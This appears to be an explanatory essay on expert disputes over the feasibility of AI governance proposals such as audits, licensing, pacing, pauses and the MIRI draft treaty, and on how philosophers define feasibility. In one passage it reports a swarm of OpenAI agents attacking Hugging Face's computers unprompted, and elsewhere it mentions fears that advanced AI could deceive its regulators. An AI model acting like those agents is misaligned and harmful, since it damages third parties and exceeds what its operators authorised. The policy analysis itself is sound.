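# Expert disagreement about whether AI governance proposals are feasible, and how debate should treat it

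## What is in dispute and who disputes it

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and company rules that constrain or oversee how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build these models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. People in the field worry that humans could lose control of such systems, that criminals or states could use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the systems could severely disrupt the economy. Some of the models' developers share these worries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

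People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about what to do. A governance proposal is a measure by which governments, companies or international bodies would constrain or oversee the development or use of AI. Critics regularly object that the more ambitious proposals could not be carried out, because China would race ahead, the president would veto the bill, or no test can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. A critic can raise any of these objections while fearing AI as much as the proposal's author does, because the objections are to the remedy. A risk claim concerns only how likely and how bad some harm from AI is.

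### The proposals, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest proposals only require developers to disclose information. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, would have made large developers publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House still wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, as Broadband Breakfast recounted in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

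Voluntary standards can cover more, but they bind nobody. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on safety auditing. The White House has since announced that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In August the administration also finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

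Outside evaluators come from an independent organisation and examine a company's models and conduct with its consent. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they work inside the company with access close to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Mandatory audits are required by law, so they do not depend on the company's consent. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy and research group, wants such a law for all frontier developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that US Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement.

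Licensing makes the developer wait for permission, which the government can refuse. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something close to licensing, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) summarises the scheme as compulsory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold, with a government power to block unsafe releases.

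Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model. It mainly determines who the law's other measures apply to. Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act both set it at 10^26 operations. The burden of a law with that threshold depends on the duty attached, since publishing a plan is less demanding than obtaining a licence.

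Pacing means limiting the rate of frontier AI progress without necessarily halting it. One form is a waiting period during which a company may not use a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Countries could also pace jointly through a conditional treaty, which binds each party only while the others keep to it. Such a treaty depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others are complying. Treaties could differ widely in scope, and Amodei has ranked possible agreements from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses to a worldwide pause.

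A pause is a halt to some specified AI development, by one actor or several, for a time or until a condition is met. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

### Feasible, effective, desirable

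A measure is feasible if the people concerned could put it into effect and keep it in effect. It is effective if it would reduce the harm it targets, and desirable if it would be worth having, even with its drawbacks, if it were feasible. A measure is technically feasible if the tools it depends on exist or someone could build them in time. It is politically feasible if someone could get the governments, companies and publics concerned to adopt it and comply with it.

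Embedded evaluators show that a proposal can be feasible while its effectiveness is still disputed. Anthropic committed to them in the same essay that proposed them, and OpenAI followed within days, so adoption was feasible. On effectiveness, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that such auditing stays under the companies' control until they settle and publish what they are committing to. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, questioned whether the wider plan was desirable, since a few powerful labs in one country would agree on the standards and speed limits.

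The definition also requires keeping a measure in effect. By December the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access the labs had promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide. A quick promise is good evidence that companies will adopt a measure, but weaker evidence that they will keep honouring it.

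People often treat feasibility and desirability as a single question. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop it first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first depends on who else would stop. Mowshowitz therefore asked him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Anyone's answer to that question would show whether they object to a pause because they think it infeasible or would reject it even if all parties, including China, agreed to it.

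### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Amodei thinks the request made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. He likens studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Besides questioning whether a pause would be useful, he doubted that it was practicable. As late as January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody had a way to enforce a deal.

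The next large appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 of them warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that the automation of AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anybody to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, one of the signatories, added that the tools have to be ready before anyone needs them. The signatories thus want the option of pacing, which they consider infeasible today but think work could make feasible.

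That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because a swarm like OpenAI's with greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. These reasons strengthen the case for a slowdown but do not make one easier to enforce. For enforcement, he proposed a plan in three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, who also make it possible to verify any later promise to slow down. Second, frontier companies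 in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting" and that some steps may prove much harder than others.

Three rivals backed Dario Amodei within days. Huamani (2026) collected the responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that slowing down would be "well worth" it. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details need work. Earlier in the year he had proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police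 themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the evaluators and the idea of deliberate pacing, but did not want a handful of companies in charge of it.

Objections came just as quickly, from parties whose cooperation the plan needs. Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded with a charge of "fearmongering". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* set that response beside Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Zuckerberg said every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces heavy liability if it does not. Huang saw no need for new laws because he considered market forces sufficient.

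### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The leading ideas, according to AP, are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reporting, transparency rules, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. Lawmakers have not agreed on which of these to put in a bill or whether federal rules should override state rules. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

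On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists them: risk assessments whenever a company begins to train or internally deploy a frontier model, compulsory testing with a government power to block, legally required embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei supports these speed limits even though he calls a pause infeasible. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

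Two academics whom Stanton interviewed disagree about the chances of any such law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto whatever Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen how inaction hurts them and may cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even a united Democratic caucus would need about eleven Republican senators and thirty Republican representatives.

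Governments have continued to talk, but about narrower issues. China said it was ready to continue official exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda of a dialogue on superintelligence in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises the agenda as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgment in control, and opening a direct line for serious incidents. None of these items limits the pace of development.

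### What the camps say can be done

Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg make the least demanding claim, that each company can manage safety on its own and no joint slowdown is needed. Trump adds that an American slowdown would give China the lead.

Amodei and Altman think the industry can slow down if rules cover every company, but neither proposes stopping. OpenAI has since suggested limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to measure those thresholds, but does not name a body to enforce them.

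Other experts take the danger seriously but doubt that anyone can organise the response. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Los Angeles Times that a slowdown is possible in theory, but that the cooperation it requires between companies and governments is currently "highly unrealistic". John Strand, who owns a security firm, argued in TechRadar that limits adopted by single companies or countries are unlikely to hold until China, the United States and the main labs negotiate together. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought the task might be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, which Amodei cites as an encouraging precedent.

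All of these doubts assume that China has to join. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that. It argues that Chinese labs stay only six to seven months behind because they follow American work closely, and that they would trail by 13 to 14 months without it. A slowdown by American labs would therefore also slow Chinese labs, at least in part, and the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. Beijing objects more to the form of cooperation on offer than to cooperation itself. UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* reports that Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning has called for joint mechanisms and warned against exclusive groups. That position is hard to reconcile with a plan whose second step is coordination among democracies.

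Supporters of a halt think it is more feasible than their opponents do. In December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to stop all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws.

Some critics of Amodei argue that milder measures are infeasible. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case regulation of models must fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

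## Writing down the proposal and the obstacle claimed

Before anyone can judge whether a proposal is feasible, they have to know what it is. "Pausing AI" could mean that one company delays a training run by six months or that every country stops for decades, and an argument against the second may not apply to the first. The objection needs to be written down too, because people say "infeasible" when they mean that nobody could do a thing, that nobody will do it, or that doing it would require giving up too much, and each claim needs different evidence.

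### Eight questions about the proposal

A proposal is specific enough to argue about when it answers eight questions:

- Actor: who has to do something, whether one company, one country or several?
- Restriction: what must they stop or limit, such as training, release, research or chip production?
- Threshold: how large or capable must a model be before the measure applies?
- Trigger: what event brings the measure into force?
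- Duration: how long does it last?
- Verification: how do others check compliance?
- Penalty: what happens to someone who breaks the rules?
- Exit: who may end the measure, and on what evidence?

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about an AI pause on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The participants began without settling these questions. They all thought AI was dangerous, but Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. It sorts their positions into five, four of which are different kinds of pause.

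The simple pause is the six-month halt proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Many of the debaters had signed the letter, yet the organisers could not find anyone to defend the halt. Most people thought AI companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. A pause that did delay training could make things worse by creating what Alexander calls a compute overhang. Chips would keep improving while nobody trained large models, and when the pause ended companies would use all the new hardware at once, so capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually.

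The surgical pause would start just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study, and would last about as long as the lead over the nearest rival. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can pause for just under two years. A leading company could in theory do this alone. If Chinese labs trail by only six to seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, a surgical pause today would be much shorter.

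The regulatory pause lasts until a government has built an agency to oversee AI. David Manheim, one of the debaters, wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator. The agency would approve small models with little scrutiny and examine frontier models closely, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves.

A total stop has no planned end. It appeals to people who expect an advanced AI to deceive its regulators, or to be too dangerous even to test. Alexander could imagine a stop delaying advanced AI by a few decades, until better algorithms and chips let people train it on a laptop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause.

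An argument against one of these pauses often fails against another. If American companies stop, China may well catch up, but the surgical pause is meant to be short enough to prevent that. The difficulty of policing laptops counts against a total stop lasting decades, but hardly against a two-year regulatory pause. Manheim wrote afterwards that many opponents "were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting". Most participants, in Alexander's words, "posted their manifesto and went home", and when they did engage with one another, they spent much of the time working out what they disagreed about.

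Clearer terms would not have ended the debate. Manheim came away convinced that most of the differences were about predictions, especially how hard it will be to make AI safe, and few were about values. He also changed his mind on some points. Gerald Monroe used the history of nuclear weapons to persuade him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Monroe could persuade him because both men had the same proposal in mind.

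### When a joint pause gets the answer to a unilateral one

Alexander returned to the problem in April 2026 with a dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. Supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and Opponent keeps answering that the United States must not pause alone. In a passage a reader quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Supporter admits that China might refuse or secretly cheat and offers to debate those worries, but complains that "we can't get past you asserting that I want a unilateral pause".

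Several readers replied that the dialogue is itself a straw man. One found it hard to believe that a single debate had gone this way. Another thought the arguments useful but could not imagine sending them to an opponent, who would take the piece as an insult. Defenders answered that Supporter raises the serious objections himself and replies to them. One claimed that the exchange reproduces, almost word for word, discussions with the investor Marc Andreessen and with David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. A critic still disagreed, because an author who writes both the objection and the reply never has to answer the opponent's next argument.

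Commenters had only anecdotes about how common the mistake is, but a milder version appears in the dispute over pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, read Amodei's point about authoritarian states as an argument against an American pause that China does not join. Mowshowitz took his follow-up question, about a pause that includes everyone, from Alexander.

Some readers who disliked the dialogue found real gaps in the joint proposal. One pointed out that the United States can only ask for a joint pause, and if China refuses, the United States must either pause anyway or carry on. This reader suspected from supporters' rhetoric that they would pause anyway, in which case Opponent's fear is reasonable. Supporters could answer this suspicion by writing into the proposal what happens if China refuses. Another reader noted that China is behind on chips and chip factories, so a pause on training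 but not chip production would give it time to catch up. Supporters could meet this objection by changing what the pause restricts.

Opponent's reply does fit some proposals. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would end its pause once comprehensive federal rules are in place, and American lawmakers could meet or fail to meet that condition regardless of what China did. Someone who responds to the bill by asking what China would do during the pause has understood it correctly.

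### A treaty with terms, and a plan with blanks

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* answers nearly all of the eight questions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published it in November 2025 as a draft treaty with a commentary on its articles. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers have made headway on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

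| Question | The draft treaty's answer |
|---|---|
| Actor | The United States and China lead a coalition and are the first members of its Executive Council. The aim is for nearly all other states to join. |
| Restriction | Large training runs, research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification, and large groups of AI chips outside monitored sites |
| Threshold | A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and no duties below that |
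| Trigger | The agreement taking effect. No dangerous capability has to appear first. |
| Duration | As long as necessary, potentially decades |
| Verification | States locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect how owners use them. They also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. |
| Penalty | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other means of disrupting the offender's project |
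| Exit | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build AI with caution |

The treaty's limits are demanding. Its ban starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, each took four to five times as much compute as the treaty would allow, so nobody could train models like them again, though people could keep using existing models. The limit on chips outside monitored sites is the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues describe many of their figures as guesses that need further study.

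The compute limit depends on the ban on research. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If that went on for five years, a training run at the treaty's limit could do what takes about 240 times as much compute today. States would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary consumer computers. A treaty that limits compute but allows research is therefore a different proposal, which would stop working sooner, and a critic should say which of the two they think would fail.

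Scher and colleagues also reject a unilateral pause. They estimate that the United States would gain about six months by stopping alone before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In the meantime, they suggest proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. So a critic who says that no government would sign the treaty tomorrow is not disagreeing with them. The disagreement is over their belief that leaders would act if they understood the danger.

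Amodei's plan for pacing covers more possibilities in less detail. For its global step he ranked four agreements by how hard they would be to reach, which the Los Angeles Times set out in order:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons or letting users do so.
2. Tests of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
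3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each country its deterrent. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.
4. "Full pacing, or even 'pause'", in which governments agree to substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

The newspaper's account gives little more than the actors and the restriction in each case. This matters little for the ban on weapons, because forbidding such work requires no compute threshold and nobody expects to lift the ban later. A testing agreement has to specify what happens to a model that fails. A speed limit needs a unit of speed, which may be hard to find. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still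 prefers "pacing" to "pause". The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested partly avoids this difficulty because days are easy to count, but the parties would still have to agree on which models are powerful enough to require the wait.

Proposals to slow AI differ in how long the delay would last. In his September essay, Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, while Scher and colleagues are prepared to wait for decades. A government that could manage the shorter delay might be unable to sustain the longer one.

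Penalties have drawn the sharpest criticism. Amodei is fairly definite about verification. He wants embedded evaluators to check companies' practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November partly met this objection by making the evaluators a legal requirement.

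Mowshowitz has a related worry about compulsory risk assessments, another of those proposals. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a company could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside the safety policy it already had. When a proposal leaves something blank or sets a requirement that companies could game, a supporter and a critic will each imagine their own version, and the critic's will usually be worse. Neither problem proves that the measure is infeasible.

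### Sorting the objection by source and strength

Objections differ in where the obstacle comes from, which determines who is qualified to assess it.

A technical objection is that a necessary tool does not exist, such as the measure of the frontier that Lambert says is missing. An administrative objection is that the tools exist, but probably no organisation has the people, money or access to use them. *ModelTalk*, for example, discussed the "monopoly on trust" held by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. If everybody trusts only one evaluator, somebody has to build up others before every frontier company can host a team of evaluators. Time and a budget could fix this, but they could not fix every technical gap.

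Amodei accepts that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support, mainly because competition law restricts deals among rivals. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The two statements are compatible because the legal problem comes from making a deal, and a company can slow its own work without one.

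Economic objections are about money and lost benefits. The *ModelTalk* discussion, for instance, also considered what an eighteen-month pause would mean in lost cancer cures. A political objection is that the people who would have to adopt the measure do not want it. Steven Cohen, for example, predicts that Trump will veto whatever Congress passes. A strategic objection concerns how rivals would respond once somebody had adopted the measure.

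One short sentence can refer to several different obstacles. "China would never go along with it" might mean that Beijing will refuse to sign, that it will sign and cheat without being detected, or that it will use an American slowdown to take the lead. Whether Beijing would sign is a political question on which a China specialist might have evidence. Whether it could cheat undetected depends on the tools for verification. Whether China could take the lead depends on its chips and on how much its labs rely on following American work. Showing that inspectors could detect cheating answers only the second objection.

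Objections also differ in strength. The strongest is that a measure is impossible. A weaker one is that it is unlikely, and a different one is that it is possible but too costly. When Sandra Wachter called the international cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic", she meant that it is unlikely, for political reasons. She suggested that governments instead hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create and restrict their access to the electricity and water that data centres use. A single country can do both, so her objection does not apply to them.

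Belrose's case against a pause shows how easily claims of different strengths blend. Some of the effects she predicted would undermine the pause itself: illegal labs would train models remotely on hardware in countries that had not joined, legal labs would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and enforcement would get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller. Others are harms that even perfect enforcement would not prevent: safety research would slow down while it waited for government approval, and relations with countries outside the pause would turn hostile.

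Another debater, Matthew Barnett, worried that a pause might last too long. He cited temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear weapons tests, and regulation so strict that it stopped nuclear plants from being built for decades. He and Belrose both opposed most pauses, but evidence that governments can keep a ban in force for a long time would weaken her objections about enforcement and support his worry about duration.

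A proposal's drawbacks bear on whether it is desirable. Scher and colleagues list those of their own treaty: it gives up beneficial AI, surrenders the American lead, creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, risks leaking secrets to inspectors, and burdens industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse. An opponent who objects that the treaty would surrender the American lead is repeating a point they concede, and has not yet shown that states could not carry out the treaty.

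### What philosophers mean by "feasible"

Political philosophers have tried to define feasibility, mostly while arguing about whether theories of justice may demand more than people will ever do. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith divide a feasibility claim into four parts: an agent, an action, the outcome the action would bring about, and the circumstances. A claim that leaves out the agent is incomplete. For example, a worldwide pause is not feasible for Anthropic, which cannot stop anyone else, but it might be feasible for the United States and China acting together.

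Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also divide obstacles into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule out an outcome whatever anybody does. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, make an outcome less likely, and people can change them over time. A hard constraint justifies the binary verdict that an outcome is infeasible, while soft constraints justify only a scalar verdict that it is more or less feasible than something else.

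Most of the obstacles to slowing AI are soft. Amodei's ranking of four agreements suits such obstacles because it is a judgement of degree. His November essay is less careful. In it he calls a pause "infeasible", a yes-or-no term, although the obstacle he cites, the behaviour of other governments, is soft. Soft constraints can still be formidable. Nobody will amend the constitutional rule on vetoes before the next Congress votes on an AI bill, so a lobbyist can treat the rule as fixed. Someone planning a treaty for the 2040s has no such reason to assume that today's leaders will still be in office.

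To place a proposal on the scale, we need a definition of feasibility. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood suggested in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007) that an action is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable chance of success if they tried. This definition excludes actions that would succeed only by a fluke. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination might guess it on the first try, so opening the safe is possible for him, but his chance of success is too small to make it feasible. People also can't cite their own reluctance as an obstacle under this definition, because it depends on their chance of success if they did try.

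Lawford-Smith developed a similar account for politics in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2013). She compares outcomes by how likely each would be if the agents concerned took the best action open to them. This is easily confused with trying. A president who raises a treaty once at a summit has tried, but his government could probably do better. Two experts could therefore give a treaty different chances of success because one imagines a token effort and the other imagines years of serious negotiation.

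David Estlund argues that being unwilling to do something does not make a person unable to do it. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he imagines a man who dumps his garbage by the roadside and pleads that he cannot bring himself to stop. The man still has a duty to stop, because he could do it if he tried. Likewise, Trump and Xi are able to sign a treaty even if forecasters are confident that they never will, and they are open to blame for not signing if they ought to. But Estlund's argument is about what people owe, and it is little help to a campaigner with one year's budget, who has to plan around what leaders will do even if they are to blame for it.

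Southwood later raised difficulties for accounts like the one he had proposed with Brennan. One is that a person may be certain to succeed if they try and yet be unable to try. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders could easily pick one up if they reached for it, but cannot make themselves reach. The problem is worse for groups. If every government tried in earnest to stop frontier AI, they would very probably succeed, since the training runs need thousands of specialised chips. But no one can decide on behalf of every government that they will all try, so the claim that a proposal is feasible if everyone tries can be true and still be of no use to any particular person.

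In *'Actual' Does Not Imply 'Feasible'* (2016), Southwood and David Wiens also attacked a popular argument from history. Reformers often reply to doubts about feasibility by saying that the abolition of slavery once seemed infeasible too. Southwood and Wiens answer that what happened by luck was not feasible, just as it was not feasible for the burglar to open the safe. Their point matters when arms control is used as a precedent for AI. Monroe and Manheim argued on the EA Forum over whether the nuclear record shows that a pause could work, and Manheim added the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning as further precedents. Scher and colleagues claim that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". If that precedent were a single treaty, Southwood and Wiens would question even the claim that the plan can be carried out.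 Several treaties, made by different leaders under different conditions, are harder to attribute to luck.

### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

The accounts that refer to trying explain how two experts can give very different probabilities without disagreeing. A measure succeeds only if someone attempts it and the attempt works, so

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt).

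Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States and China will seriously attempt a treaty to limit AI, and a 40% chance that the treaty would work if they did. The chance of a working treaty is then 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. If someone asks whether such a treaty is feasible, the expert might answer "40%", meaning the chance that it would work if the countries tried. A colleague with exactly the same beliefs might answer "2%", meaning that a working treaty will probably never exist. An audience would wrongly conclude that the first expert is more optimistic than the second.

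The opposite error is to see agreement where there is none. Suppose another expert thinks a serious attempt fairly likely, at 40%, but gives it only a 5% chance of working. This expert also forecasts a 2% chance of success. The two would want to spend money on different things, because the first thinks the main problem is persuading governments and the second thinks it is the treaty. If both governments announced a serious attempt, the first expert's forecast would rise to 40% and the second's to 5%.

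Experts who use the formula have to agree on what counts as an attempt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Washington proposes a treaty, a 50% chance that Beijing then joins, and a 40% chance that the treaty works once both are in. The overall chance is again 2%. But the chance of success given an attempt is 40% if "attempt" means that both have joined, and 20% if it means that Washington has proposed the treaty, because Beijing's refusal then counts as a failed attempt. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith raise the same issue when they insist on naming the agent.

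"Success" needs a definition as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and most people credit it with keeping down the number of nuclear states. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. An AI treaty with that record would be a success for someone who wants to delay superintelligence by some years. It would be a failure by MIRI's standard, because Scher and colleagues hold that nobody may build a superintelligence even once. An expert's estimate of the probability of success can change a great deal depending on which standard they choose.

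The formula also explains why someone might recommend an attempt that they expect to fall short. Before the talks between the United States and China in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wrote that "no one should expect the September dialogue to produce an AI treaty". It still urged both sides to share their fears of losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate its speed, because it saw signs of an opening and thought that ignoring the opening would be more foolish than testing it. Since the think tank already expected no treaty, a critic who disagreed with its recommendation would have to argue that the attempt was not worth making, perhaps because failed talks do harm or because China would use them to stall.

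Forecasts of this sort can affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose that officials hear the expert say "2%", conclude that a treaty is hopeless and drop the idea, so that the chance of an attempt falls from 5% to 1%. The chance of a working treaty then falls to 0.4%. The forecast has helped to cause the failure it predicted. That does not refute the forecast, although campaigners sometimes think it does, because the expert said that a treaty was very unlikely and the officials' decision made it even less likely.

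A prediction can come true even when the reason given for it is false. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), described a sound bank that collapses because a rumour of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Someone who said that morning that the bank was insolvent and would collapse was right about the collapse but wrong about the insolvency. Similarly, "there will be no treaty" may come true because people believed it, even though "a treaty would not work if they tried" was false all along. In that case, the failure to get a treaty is no evidence about whether one would have worked, because nobody tried it.

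An expert can avoid some of this damage, without hiding an honest forecast, by giving both numbers. Officials who hear only "two per cent" cannot tell whether the expert doubts that they will try or thinks the proposal would fail even if they did. In the first case the outcome depends largely on them, and in the second they should look for a better measure. Without knowing which is meant, they may abandon a treaty whose main weakness was that they did not intend to attempt it.

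## Reading surveys of expert opinion on feasibility

Since 2023, researchers have asked several groups of experts which AI governance measures they want and which they expect to see. The results are easy to misquote. An expert who ticks "unlikely" may doubt that governments will attempt a measure or doubt that it would work, and few questionnaires separate the two. The percentages also depend on who answered and how the researchers worded the question. For example, an American panel and a European panel disagree much less than their results suggest. The American panel rated voluntary safety standards among the most promising measures, while the European panel rejected industry self-regulation.

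### How a Delphi study works

Both panels took part in Delphi studies, which survey experts in several rounds, usually anonymously, with feedback between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve forecasts of technology and politics.

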